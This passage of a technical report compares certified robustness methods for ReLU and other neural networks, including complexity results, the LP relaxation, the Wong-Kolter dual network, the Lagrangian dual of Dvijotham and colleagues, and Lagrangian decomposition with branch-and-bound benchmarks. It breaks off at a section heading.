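# Certified robustness methods for neural networks compared: semidefinite relaxations, dual methods, Fast-Lin and CROWN, and the architectures each supports

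## The certification problem and what a relaxation does

Research on certified robustness seeks to prove that a neural network's answer will not change when someone alters its input slightly. The demand for proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs, most often images, that an attacker has changed too little for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Researchers first developed defences and tested them against existing attacks, but stronger attacks kept defeating them. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, recall one defence that was broken within five days and seven more from a single 2018 conference that were broken by one paper.

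A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the class a network predicts for a particular input. It therefore covers even attacks within that set that nobody has invented yet. But it applies to only one network, one input and one set of perturbations, and Raghunathan and colleagues concede that many successful attacks make visible changes that fall outside the usual sets.

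### The worst-case margin

A feed-forward classifier passes its input through a sequence of layers. Write x for the input and set z⁽⁰⁾ = x. Layer k forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values,

> y⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾,

where the matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾ and the vector b⁽ᵏ⁾ hold the weights and biases that training has fixed. It then applies an activation function to each entry. Most work on certification assumes the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), so that z⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(y⁽ᵏ⁾). A neuron with a positive input is on and passes the value through; a neuron with a negative input is off and outputs zero. The last layer, number L, has no activation. Its entries are the class scores, and the network predicts the class with the highest one.

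The perturbation ball around a clean input x̄ contains every x with ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ ε, and the norm determines its shape. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest absolute change to any coordinate, the ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean distance, and the ℓ1 norm measures the sum of the absolute changes. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel at once by up to a tenth of the range.

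For a true class t and a rival class r, the margin is the true score minus the rival score. If the margin stays positive over the whole ball for every rival, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction. So certification comes down to one minimisation per rival:

> minimise y⁽ᴸ⁾ₜ − y⁽ᴸ⁾ᵣ over x and all the y⁽ᵏ⁾ and z⁽ᵏ⁾, subject to
>
> ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ ε and z⁽⁰⁾ = x,
>
> y⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ for k = 1, …, L,
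>
> z⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(y⁽ᵏ⁾) for k = 1, …, L − 1.

Although x determines every neuron's value, treating those values as variables isolates the source of the non-convexity. The objective is linear, the ball is convex, the weighted sums are linear equations, and only the ReLU equations in the last line make the problem non-convex. Some papers instead maximise the rival's lead over the true class, in which case a certificate needs an upper bound below zero.

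### Why exact answers are out of reach

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the classic argument that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. The problem is to decide whether some input satisfies given linear conditions on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs, and the paper shows that a solver for it would also solve 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of propositional logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals (variables or their negations), and an assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies it if every clause contains a true literal. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause with literal values q₁, q₂, q₃, it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if any literal is 1 and 0 if all of them are 0. The output is the sum of these values, so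 it can equal the number of clauses only if the formula has a satisfying assignment.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) pointed out an error in this proof. Network inputs are real numbers, and the extra neurons that Katz and colleagues added to exclude values between 0 and 1 let all such values through. Sälzer and Lange substituted the expression max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero exactly when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues later published their own repair. The corrected proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of on/off patterns, up to 2ⁿ for n ReLUs. Once the pattern is fixed, what remains is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, so the problem becomes polynomial for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs.

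A remark in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a shorter argument for the same conclusion. For any graph, each vertex i gets an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and each edge between i and j gets two neurons, ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) and ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), which sum to |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The network outputs the total over all edges. This total is convex in each input separately, so some maximum lies at a corner of the box, where every input is 0 or 1. Each corner splits the vertices into two groups, and the output there is the number of edges between the groups. Maximising a network with a single hidden layer over an ℓ∞ ball therefore solves MAX-CUT, which is also NP-hard, even to approximate within a certain constant factor.

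Depth can make certification hard, just as width can. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether a network's output never exceeds a bound is coNP-complete, even with one input number and at most four neurons per layer. coNP-completeness is the counterpart of NP-completeness for claims about all inputs, as certificates require.

Approximating robustness with a guarantee can also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) considers the radius of the largest ball that contains no adversarial example. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this radius for ℓ1 balls within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For scale, ln 10,000 is about 9.2. The proof reduces from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a collection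 that together contain every element. Each set becomes an input and each element a hidden neuron, and the output is positive only if the inputs near 1 correspond to a complete cover. The clean input is all zeros, so the ℓ1 distance to an adversarial example is roughly the number of chosen sets, and a good estimate of the smallest such distance would give a good estimate of the size of the smallest cover. The theorem doesn't settle how well one can approximate the margin in a fixed ℓ∞ ball, though the MAX-CUT construction suggests that this may be hard too.

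All of these are worst-case results, and the networks in the proofs look nothing like an image classifier. But hard cases do not always depend on finely tuned weights. Soltanalian added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ to every weight and bias and showed that, under a standard complexity assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact verifier can then run in expected polynomial time for every starting network. He notes that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. In practice, Katz and colleagues proved properties of collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, for which their solver could skip many of the on/off choices, but Weng and colleagues report that verifying a single data point on a network of that size can take a few hours.

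### Relaxation and one-sided error

A relaxation replaces the hard problem with an easier one that allows everything the true network can do, and more. Minimising over a larger set can only give a smaller or equal minimum, so the relaxed minimum is a lower bound on the true worst-case margin. If the bound is positive for every rival class, the true margin is positive too, and the input is certified. If the bound is negative for some rival class, an adversarial example may exist, or the bound may be negative only because the relaxation allows neuron values that no real input produces.

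A relaxation can therefore err only by failing to certify a robust input. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes a test that flags every adversarial example but may also flag some harmless inputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) calls a verifier sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. Every method compared here is sound in that sense, at least in exact arithmetic. The methods differ in completeness, which means deciding every case given enough time. A relaxation used on its own is usually incomplete, so it may leave some cases undecided.

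For a network with l layers of w neurons, *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) lists worst-case running times of order 2ˡʷ for complete methods and l·w³ for bounding the network with linear inequalities. A complete verifier can still use a relaxation, as in branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, such as a certain neuron being on or off, and applies a fast bound to each case until every one is settled.

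Attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) search the ball for an input with a low margin. The margin they find is an upper bound on the true minimum, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies, and it can be no higher than the accuracy under a PGD attack. When the two accuracies are close, both the attack and the certificate must be good. A wide gap can come from a weak attack, a loose certificate, or both.

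Relaxed problems can themselves be slow to solve, but weak duality gives valid bounds without solving them exactly. To bound the minimum of f(v) subject to g(v) ≤ 0, we can drop the constraint and minimise f(v) + λg(v) for any multiplier λ ≥ 0. At the constrained solution v*, the added term is zero or negative, so the new objective is at most f(v*), and so is its minimum over all v. Every λ ≥ 0 therefore gives a lower bound on f(v*). For an equality constraint, λ may have either sign. The choice of λ affects how tight the bound is but cannot produce a false certificate, so a solver that stops early, or a rule that guesses the multipliers, still produces a proof.

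### Bounding one neuron at a time

Nearly every relaxation of a ReLU network needs pre-activation bounds: for each neuron, a number l below and a number u above every value that can enter its activation function while x stays in the ball. The cheapest way to get them is interval arithmetic. If a neuron computes 2v₁ − 3v₂ + 1 and both v₁ and v₂ lie between 0 and 1, its lowest possible value takes v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 1 and equals −2, and its highest takes v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0 and equals 3. In general, split the weight matrix W into its positive entries W₊ and its negative entries W₋. If the layer's inputs lie between the vectors p and q, then

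> l = W₊p + W₋q + b and u = W₊q + W₋p + b.

For the first layer under an ℓ∞ ball, p = x̄ − ε and q = x̄ + ε, and the formula reduces to the neuron's clean value plus or minus ε times the sum of its absolute weights. For later layers, p and q are the bounds on the previous layer's outputs, max(l, 0) and max(u, 0). One sweep through the network computes all the bounds, with the same order of computation as evaluating the network. But interval arithmetic lets each input to a neuron take its own worst value, even if no single x could produce all of those values together, and the resulting slack accumulates from layer to layer.

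If a neuron's lower bound l ≥ 0, the neuron is on over the whole ball and its ReLU equation is z = y. If its upper bound u ≤ 0, it is off over the whole ball and z = 0. Both equations are linear, so a relaxation represents these stable neurons exactly. The remaining neurons, with l < 0 < u, are unstable, and all of the non-convexity comes from them. Tighter bounds help by making some unstable neurons stable and narrowing the range of the rest.

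For an unstable neuron, plot the input y along the horizontal axis and the output z along the vertical one. The graph of ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs at 45 degrees to (u, u). Join its two ends with a straight line and the result is a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph between l and u. Three inequalities describe it:

> z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

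At y = 0, a ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to −ul/(u − l), which is 1.2 for the neuron above, with l = −2 and u = 3. Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns the margin problem over an ℓ∞ ball into a linear program, called the LP relaxation. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) was an early paper to use such a linear approximation, as an aid to an exact search. Much of the later work solves this linear program, bounds its optimal value with less computation, or seeks tighter bounds than it gives.

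### A network with two neurons

A small example from Raghunathan and colleagues makes the differences between methods visible. The network has two inputs, each between −ε and ε, and two hidden neurons,

> z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the task is to maximise z₁ + z₂. Here a method must supply an upper bound, and lower is better.

The true maximum is 2ε. Because max(a, 0) + max(b, 0) is the largest of 0, a, b and a + b, the objective equals the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. None of these can exceed 2ε, and 2x₁ reaches 2ε when x₁ = ε.

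Interval arithmetic gives twice that. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ range from −2ε to 2ε, so it bounds each neuron's output by 2ε and their sum by 4ε. The sum can't reach 4ε, because z₁ = 2ε requires x₂ = ε and z₂ = 2ε requires x₂ = −ε. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats each neuron separately and ignores that they share inputs.

Suppose a rival class scores z₁ + z₂ and the true class scores a constant 1. The prediction is safe for every ε below 1/2, but interval arithmetic can certify it only for ε below 1/4. This report applies each family of methods to these two neurons and compares how much of the gap it closes between the interval bound of 4ε and the true maximum of 2ε. The LP relaxation lowers the bound to 3ε, and the semidefinite relaxation lowers it to about 2.41ε.

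This report compares three families of methods. Dual methods choose multipliers and compute a bound from them, which is valid by weak duality. Linear bound propagation, which includes Fast-Lin and CROWN, bounds each activation between two linear functions and substitutes backwards layer by layer until the bound depends only on the input. Semidefinite relaxations replace products of neuron values with entries of a positive semidefinite matrix, which lets them constrain neurons jointly. The comparison excludes randomised smoothing, a popular alternative, because it certifies a different classifier, one that averages the network's predictions over random noise.

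In practice, the families differ in which layers and activation functions they can handle, how tight their bounds are for the computing time they take, whether they work only on networks trained with the method in mind, and how they perform on shared benchmarks.

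## Dual methods: the Wong-Kolter dual network and the Lagrangian of Dvijotham and colleagues

A computer can solve a linear program (LP) in polynomial time, but a certificate based on the LP relaxation needs many of them. Each rival class requires one LP, with variables for every neuron in the network. To get the tightest pre-activation bounds that the relaxation allows, a verifier must also solve two LPs per neuron, one for the lower bound l and one for the upper bound u. It must go through the layers in order, because the triangle relaxations of one layer are part of the LPs for the next.

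Wong and Kolter, in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, certify a small convolutional network for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Its hidden layers have 3,136, 1,568 and 100 neurons. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each neuron in the first hidden layer. For one image at one radius, bounding the neurons in the other two layers takes 3,336 LPs, and the nine rival classes add nine more. Wong and Kolter considered even those nine too much computation to repeat for every image.

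### A bound from one backward pass

Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so a good rule for choosing them can replace the solver. Wong and Kolter found a rule that needs a single backward pass through the network. The derivation here follows one of the two in their appendix.

Let c be the vector with 1 in the true class's position, −1 in the rival's and 0 elsewhere, so that the margin is c·y⁽ᴸ⁾. Give each layer equation a vector of multipliers ν⁽ᵏ⁾ and minimise

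> c·y⁽ᴸ⁾ + Σₖ ν⁽ᵏ⁾·(y⁽ᵏ⁾ − W⁽ᵏ⁾z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ − b⁽ᵏ⁾)

without enforcing the layer equations. The input x still has to stay in the ball, and each neuron's pair (y, z) has to stay in its triangle, or on its line if the neuron is stable. By weak duality, this minimum cannot exceed the true worst-case margin.

Setting ν⁽ᴸ⁾ = −c cancels the outputs y⁽ᴸ⁾. Write ν̂⁽ᵏ⁾ = (W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾)ᵀν⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, where ᵀ stands for the transpose. The remaining terms then regroup into

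> −Σₖ ν⁽ᵏ⁾·b⁽ᵏ⁾ − ν̂⁽⁰⁾·x + Σⱼ (νⱼyⱼ − ν̂ⱼzⱼ),

where j runs over all hidden neurons. No constraint links one neuron to another any more, so each term has its own small minimisation.

The input term is smallest when every coordinate of x moves by ε in the direction that hurts most, which gives −ν̂⁽⁰⁾·x̄ − ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁. A neuron that is always on has z = y, and setting ν = ν̂ makes its term vanish. A neuron that is always off has z = 0, and ν = 0 does the same. For an unstable neuron the expression νy − ν̂z is linear, so its minimum over the triangle lies at one of the corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) and equals

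> min{ νl, 0, (ν − ν̂)u }.

Suppose ν̂ is positive. Raising ν lowers νl and raises (ν − ν̂)u, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at ν = ν̂·u/(u − l). Both corners then give νl, which is negative, so relaxing this neuron lowers the bound by |νl|. If ν̂ is negative, any ν between ν̂ and 0 makes the minimum exactly 0, so relaxing the neuron does not lower the bound. Wong and Kolter write this free choice of ν as ν = αν̂, with α anywhere in [0, 1].

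Put together, the rules form what Wong and Kolter call the dual network:

> ν⁽ᴸ⁾ = −c,
>
> ν̂⁽ᵏ⁾ = (W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾)ᵀν⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ for k = L − 1, …, 0,
>
> νⱼ = 0 if neuron j is always off,
>
> νⱼ = ν̂ⱼ if it is always on,
>
> νⱼ = ν̂ⱼ·uⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ) if it is unstable and ν̂ⱼ ≥ 0,
>
> νⱼ = αⱼν̂ⱼ if it is unstable and ν̂ⱼ < 0.

The resulting lower bound on the margin is

> J = −Σₖ ν⁽ᵏ⁾·b⁽ᵏ⁾ − ν̂⁽⁰⁾·x̄ − ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁ + Σ lⱼ·max(νⱼ, 0),

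with the last sum over the unstable neurons. Their theorem states that maximising J over all the slopes α is the dual of the LP relaxation. The computation closely resembles backpropagation, the backward pass that gives gradients in ordinary training. Backpropagation multiplies by 0 or 1 at each ReLU, and the dual network multiplies by a fraction wherever the ReLU could go either way. A convolutional layer needs no special treatment, because its transpose is also a standard operation. For a ball in another norm, only the term ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁ changes: it takes the dual norm instead, which is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 ball.

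Geometrically, α is the slope of a line that bounds z from below. When ν̂ is negative, small values of z are the worst case, so the lower sides of the triangle, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y, determine the bound. Setting α = 0 uses only z ≥ 0, α = 1 uses only z ≥ y, and values in between use z ≥ αy.

Wong and Kolter fix α at u/(u − l) instead of optimising it. The same fraction applies when ν̂ is positive, so the sign of ν̂ no longer matters and the whole backward pass becomes linear. This convenience is a better reason for the choice than their other argument, that u/(u − l) is the largest α that does not loosen the bound. That argument looks mistaken because, in their own formula for J, a negative ν adds nothing at its neuron, whatever α is, and α matters only through its effect on earlier layers.

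### The two neurons again

The goal in the introduction's example is to maximise z₁ + z₂, where z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and both inputs lie between −ε and ε. This is equivalent to minimising −(z₁ + z₂), so c = −1 and the backward pass starts from ν⁽²⁾ = 1.

The output weights are both 1, so ν̂⁽¹⁾ = (1, 1). Both neurons have l = −2ε and u = 2ε, which makes the fraction u/(u − l) equal to 1/2, and so ν⁽¹⁾ = (1/2, 1/2). Multiplying by the transposed first-layer weights gives

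> ν̂⁽⁰⁾ = (1/2 + 1/2, 1/2 − 1/2) = (1, 0).

There are no biases and the clean input is zero, which leaves two terms in J. The input term is −ε·(1 + 0) = −ε, and the relaxation term is −2ε·(1/2 + 1/2) = −2ε. So J = −3ε, and z₁ + z₂ is at most 3ε.

This is exactly the LP's value. At x = (ε, 0) both neurons receive ε, so each ReLU outputs ε and the true sum is 2ε. The triangle relaxation allows each output to reach 2ε(ε + 2ε)/(4ε) = 1.5ε, for a sum of 3ε. The second input does not appear in the dual bound because its effects on the two neurons cancel. Interval arithmetic misses that cancellation and gives 4ε. If the true class has a constant score of 1, the dual bound certifies ε < 1/3, compared with ε < 1/4 for interval arithmetic and a true limit of 1/2.

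Other multipliers also give valid bounds. With ν⁽¹⁾ = (t, t) for t between 0 and 1, the corner formula gives an upper bound of (4 − 2t)ε when t ≤ 1/2 and 6tε when t ≥ 1/2. This equals the interval bound, 4ε, at t = 0 and falls to 3ε at t = 1/2. It then rises to 6ε at t = 1, which is useless because the interval bound is tighter.

The slopes α did not affect this bound, because ν̂⁽¹⁾ was positive. They do affect the lower bound on z₁ + z₂, whose true minimum is 0. Here c = 1 and ν̂⁽¹⁾ = (−1, −1). The fixed choice α = 1/2 gives ν̂⁽⁰⁾ = (−1, 0) and a lower bound of −ε, while α = 0 gives the exact bound, 0. So the fixed slope can give a looser bound than the LP, even on a network this small. Fast-Lin, described in the next section, uses the same slope, and CROWN chooses it neuron by neuron.

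### Reusing the pass for every layer

The dual network needs l and u for every hidden neuron, and Wong and Kolter get them from the dual network itself. A pre-activation value in the third layer is the output of a smaller network that stops there. The same J, with c picking out that neuron, therefore bounds it from below, and with the sign of c reversed it bounds it from above. The algorithm works forward:

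1. Compute l and u for the first hidden layer from the interval formula.
2. Sort that layer's neurons into on, off and unstable, and record the multiplier of each one: 1, 0 or u/(u − l).
3. Use these multipliers to bound every neuron of the next layer, sort that layer too, and continue to the output.

Because the multipliers do not depend on signs, one matrix computation serves for both ends of the range. Let ψ be the value the neuron would have at the clean input if every unstable ReLU simply multiplied its input by u/(u − l). With the backward pass started from 1 at the neuron in question, its bounds are

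> upper = ψ + ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁ − Σ lⱼ·max(νⱼ, 0),
>
> lower = ψ − ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁ + Σ lⱼ·max(−νⱼ, 0),

with sums over the unstable neurons in earlier layers. Moving one layer further only requires multiplying the stored matrices by that layer's multipliers and weights.

The dual network can give much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. Wong and Kolter tested a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs. At a small radius, the first output ranges from 1.81 to 1.85. Their method's output region was close to the true one, while the layer-by-layer interval bounds ran from −11.68 to 13.47. Their region became much looser as they enlarged the ball, because more neurons became unstable and each one added slack.

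Bounding every layer also takes the most computation. It requires one forward pass for each input coordinate (784 for an MNIST image) and one more for each unstable neuron, starting from that neuron's layer. Wong and Kolter acknowledged that this step scales worst, and they ruled out photographs as large as ImageNet's unless someone found a shortcut.

Wong and Kolter measured how much the fixed slope loosens the bound by solving the LP exactly for their MNIST network. The two bounds nearly coincided when the network was trained to minimise the fixed-slope bound, but were much further apart when it was randomly initialised or trained in the ordinary way. The faster fixed-slope bound is therefore a good substitute for the LP solution mainly on networks trained to minimise it. A later section covers this dependence on training.

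Besides testing a single radius, the pass can compute a lower bound on an input's distance to the decision boundary. Certification gets monotonically harder as ε grows, so Newton's method can search for the largest ε at which J is still positive. In Wong and Kolter's experiments, the search took five or six steps per image.

### Multipliers on the activations too

The dual network assumes ReLUs, and optimising α turns a convex problem into a non-convex one, because the slopes of different layers multiply each other. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues avoid both problems in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) by starting from the exact verification problem and relaxing all of its equations. They assign multipliers ν to the layer equations, as before, and multipliers λ to the activation equations z = h(y), where h can be any activation function. The only constraints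 they keep are the ball around the input and an interval for each y and each z.

They state the problem as finding the largest violation of a property. Written as a lower bound on the margin instead, their function is the minimum of

> c·y⁽ᴸ⁾ + Σₖ ν⁽ᵏ⁾·(y⁽ᵏ⁾ − W⁽ᵏ⁾z⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ − b⁽ᵏ⁾) + Σₖ λ⁽ᵏ⁾·(z⁽ᵏ⁾ − h(y⁽ᵏ⁾)).

With ν⁽ᴸ⁾ = −c and the same shorthand ν̂ as above, this splits into problems that each involve one variable, apart from the one for the input:

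- for each activation output z, minimise (λ − ν̂)z over its interval, which puts z at one end or the other depending on the sign of λ − ν̂;
- for each pre-activation value y, minimise νy − λh(y) over [l, u];
- for the input, minimise −ν̂⁽⁰⁾·x over the ball, which gives −ν̂⁽⁰⁾·x̄ − ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁ as before.

Adding up the minima and subtracting Σₖ ν⁽ᵏ⁾·b⁽ᵏ⁾ gives a bound d(ν, λ). For a ReLU, the second problem can be solved by evaluating its objective at l, 0 and u.

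The outer problem is to maximise d over ν and λ. It has no constraints, since multipliers on equations may have either sign. The function d is concave because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in ν and λ, so every local maximum is global. Because d has kinks, Dvijotham and colleagues use a subgradient method, a version of gradient ascent that tolerates them. The values of x, y and z that solve the inner problem usually violate the equations, and the violations y − Wz − b and z − h(y) are the slopes of d with respect to ν and λ. Each step therefore solves the small problems, measures the violations and moves each multiplier in proportion to its violation.

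A verifier can stop this process at any step because, by weak duality, d(ν, λ) is always a valid bound. By contrast, an LP solver that works through feasible points of the relaxation approaches the relaxed minimum from above, so if it is stopped early, its value may be higher than the true margin and can't certify robustness.

For ReLU networks, the second theorem in the paper states that the best value of d equals the value of the LP relaxation. This is because the inner problem minimises a linear function of (y, z) over the ReLU graph, and a linear function has the same minimum over a graph as over the smallest convex region that contains it. For a ReLU, that region is the triangle. The dual therefore gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation, even though no triangle appears in it, and the optimum for the two-neuron example is again 3ε.

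The same reasoning explains why the recipe extends to other activation functions. Only the problem in y involves h, and it is one-dimensional. For a sigmoid σ, the minimum lies either at l or u or where the derivative vanishes, that is, where σ(y)(1 − σ(y)) = ν/λ. This is a quadratic equation in σ(y) with solutions

> σ(y) = (1 ± √(1 − 4ν/λ))/2,

so the verifier inverts the sigmoid, discards any point outside [l, u], and compares at most four values. The hyperbolic tangent works the same way. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several inputs, needs a case for each input that could be the largest. If no formula exists, Dvijotham and colleagues cut [l, u] into pieces and bound the terms νy and −λh(y) separately on each piece, and the result becomes as accurate as one likes when the pieces shrink. Checking h at grid points alone would be quicker but would not amount to a proof.

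The input set is just as flexible, because the method only has to minimise a linear function over it. Dvijotham and colleagues give the example of an attacker who may change at most k pixels, each by at most ε. The verifier ranks the pixels by how much changing each one can lower the objective and picks the top k.

The bound still depends on the intervals for y and z. The paper starts with interval arithmetic, then suggests running the dual on each neuron to tighten its interval, stopping these runs early if time is short. A final run bounds the margin.

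### What Dvijotham and colleagues tested

For ReLUs the optimum of the dual equals the LP value, so Dvijotham and colleagues focused their image experiments on networks with tanh and sigmoid activations. They allowed 300 seconds for each pair of test image and target label. The dual gave an upper bound on the error rate under attack, and an optimisation-based attack gave a lower bound, so the gap between the two bounds is the share of test images left undecided.

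The two curves almost touched for perturbations of up to 2 units on the 0–255 pixel scale. The comparison method was an earlier semidefinite bound by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, which applies only to networks with one hidden layer and gave a non-trivial bound only for the smallest model, with 20 hidden units. It is a weak baseline for deep networks, so the result is stronger evidence that the dual works on smooth activations at small radii than that it beats semidefinite methods in general.

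They also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using adversarial training, which trains a network on images perturbed to fool it. They claimed the first non-trivial verified bounds on CIFAR-10 but conceded that the model was "rather poor". They also acknowledged that networks trained to be certifiable did better at large radii, such as 0.1 on the 0–1 pixel scale (about 26 on the 0–255 scale), but argued that their verifier can be applied however a network was trained.

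Two other experiments tested properties beyond the classification of one image. In the first, a network predicted from a GitHub repository's history whether it would pass 40 commits within 250 days, and an attacker could alter the input features by up to 3% at each time step to make the prediction flip over time. The dual determined which classes were reachable on each day, and dynamic programming combined the days into a bound on the total number of flips. In the second, the attacker could divide one perturbation budget between two MNIST digits, and the experiment bounded the error in their predicted sum. On a sigmoid network with two hidden layers, this bound stayed close to the error caused by the best attack.

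None of this guarantees in advance how tight the dual will be on a given network. The paper proves a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. If the inputs lie in an ℓ2 ball of small enough radius, a simple iteration converges to the exact worst case. The permitted radius depends on the size of the gradient at the clean input and on how fast that gradient can change. At larger radii, a small semidefinite program exactly solves a quadratic approximation, which misses the true value by at most a constant times ε³. Dvijotham and colleagues describe these assumptions as too strong for most practical networks.

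### Lagrangian decomposition

The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues has two multipliers per neuron, and a poor choice of λ can loosen the bound even when ν is well chosen. In the two-neuron example, with the best layer multipliers, ν⁽¹⁾ = (1/2, 1/2), and λ = 0, the two problems in z contribute −4ε, those in y contribute −2ε and the input contributes −ε, so the upper bound is 7ε. Setting λ = ν̂ = (1, 1) brings it back to 3ε. The optimiser has to find this relation, although the weights determine it.

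*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) removes the second set of multipliers. The method starts from the convex triangle relaxation and divides the network into blocks, each consisting of an activation layer and the linear layer after it. It makes two copies of the pre-activation vector between adjacent blocks, yᴬ as the output of the earlier block and yᴮ as the input to the later one. Replacing the constraint yᴬ = yᴮ with a term weighted by a multiplier ρ allows each block to be minimized separately, and the bound is the sum of these minima.

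This is the regrouped expression that the Wong-Kolter derivation started from, before any rule fixed the multipliers, with ρ in place of ν. For each unstable neuron, it is again enough to check the three corners of its triangle. Bunel and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the decomposition gives a bound at least as tight as that of Dvijotham and colleagues for the same ν, whatever λ is. Both bounds equal the LP bound at the optimum, so the advantage of the decomposition is that a solver gets there faster.

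They offer two solvers. The supergradient solver moves ρ in the direction yᴮ − yᴬ, the difference between the copies, with a step size that the user has to schedule. The proximal solver adds a quadratic penalty on this difference, which lets it compute its best step sizes from a formula, but each iteration takes more computation. For sigmoids, they derive the convex region around the curve and also solve the block problems in closed form.

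In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) extend the analysis and show that any bound from a fast one-pass method, including CROWN and the Wong-Kolter pass, corresponds to a particular setting of ρ. One backward pass is enough to find that setting, so an iterative solver can start from the CROWN bound and improve on it. Interval arithmetic corresponds to setting every multiplier to zero.

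The steps that take the most computation are all multiplications by W or its transpose, the same operations used to run and train a network. Deep learning software performs these in large batches on graphics processors (GPUs) and handles convolutions without building their full weight matrices. Bunel and colleagues report solving several hundred linear programs at once on one GPU. The bounds for neurons in the same layer are independent, so they can be computed in one batch, but the layers must be processed in order.

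De Palma and colleagues measured the bounds on CIFAR-10 images, using a convolutional network of 6,244 ReLUs that they had adversarially trained against perturbations of 8/255 and tested at 12/255. Every method used the same pre-activation bounds, so only the last step differed. They compared the results with the exact LP value from Gurobi, a commercial solver. CROWN took about a thousandth of the time of the iterative dual methods, but its bounds were looser. In equal time, the supergradient solver gave consistently tighter bounds than the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, and the proximal solver's bounds were tighter still on average. Stopping Gurobi early saved little time and made its bounds much worse, because each iteration of its algorithm takes so long.

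Whether tighter bounds are worth the extra time depends on the use. De Palma and colleagues also tested each bounding method inside the same branch-and-bound verifier, on 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 (base), 6,244 (wide) and 6,756 (deep) ReLUs. For each property, the verifier checked whether one image's classification could change to one particular wrong class. The table gives the average time per property, counting timeouts as a full hour, and the share of properties that exceeded the one-hour limit.

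| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact LP (Gurobi on 6 processor cores) | 1,352 s, 25% | 1,237 s, 17% | 783 s, 7% |
| One pass (better of Wong-Kolter and CROWN) | 2,418 s, 66% | 3,043 s, 84% | 2,055 s, 53% |
| Dual of Dvijotham and colleagues | 813 s, 20% | 639 s, 13% | 257 s, 4% |
| Decomposition, supergradient | 776 s, 19% | 562 s, 12% | 229 s, 3% |
| Decomposition, proximal | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |

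The one-pass bounds were so loose that the verifier had to split the base network's problems into about 726,000 cases on average, compared with 166,000 with the proximal solver and 7,000 with the exact LP. The LP needed the fewest cases but was slower overall than the iterative dual methods, which gave bounds of intermediate tightness and were fastest on all three networks.

Most of that speed-up came from running a dual method on a GPU, and much less came from the decomposition. The proximal solver was between 1.7 and 3.8 times as fast as Gurobi, but it was barely faster or slower than the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues on the base network, and it saved about a fifth of the time on the two larger ones. The hardware was also unequal, since the proximal solver ran on a GPU and Gurobi on ordinary processor cores. The 2020 paper reported larger gains, for instance 385 seconds against Gurobi's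 3,007 on the deep network, but there Gurobi ran on a single core and took its cases one at a time. De Palma and colleagues count the ability to use a GPU as a merit of the method, which is fair for a user who has one. Their headline speed-up, a factor of up to 50 over earlier complete verifiers, is for their whole system, which also has a better rule for choosing which neuron to split.

### The case for duals

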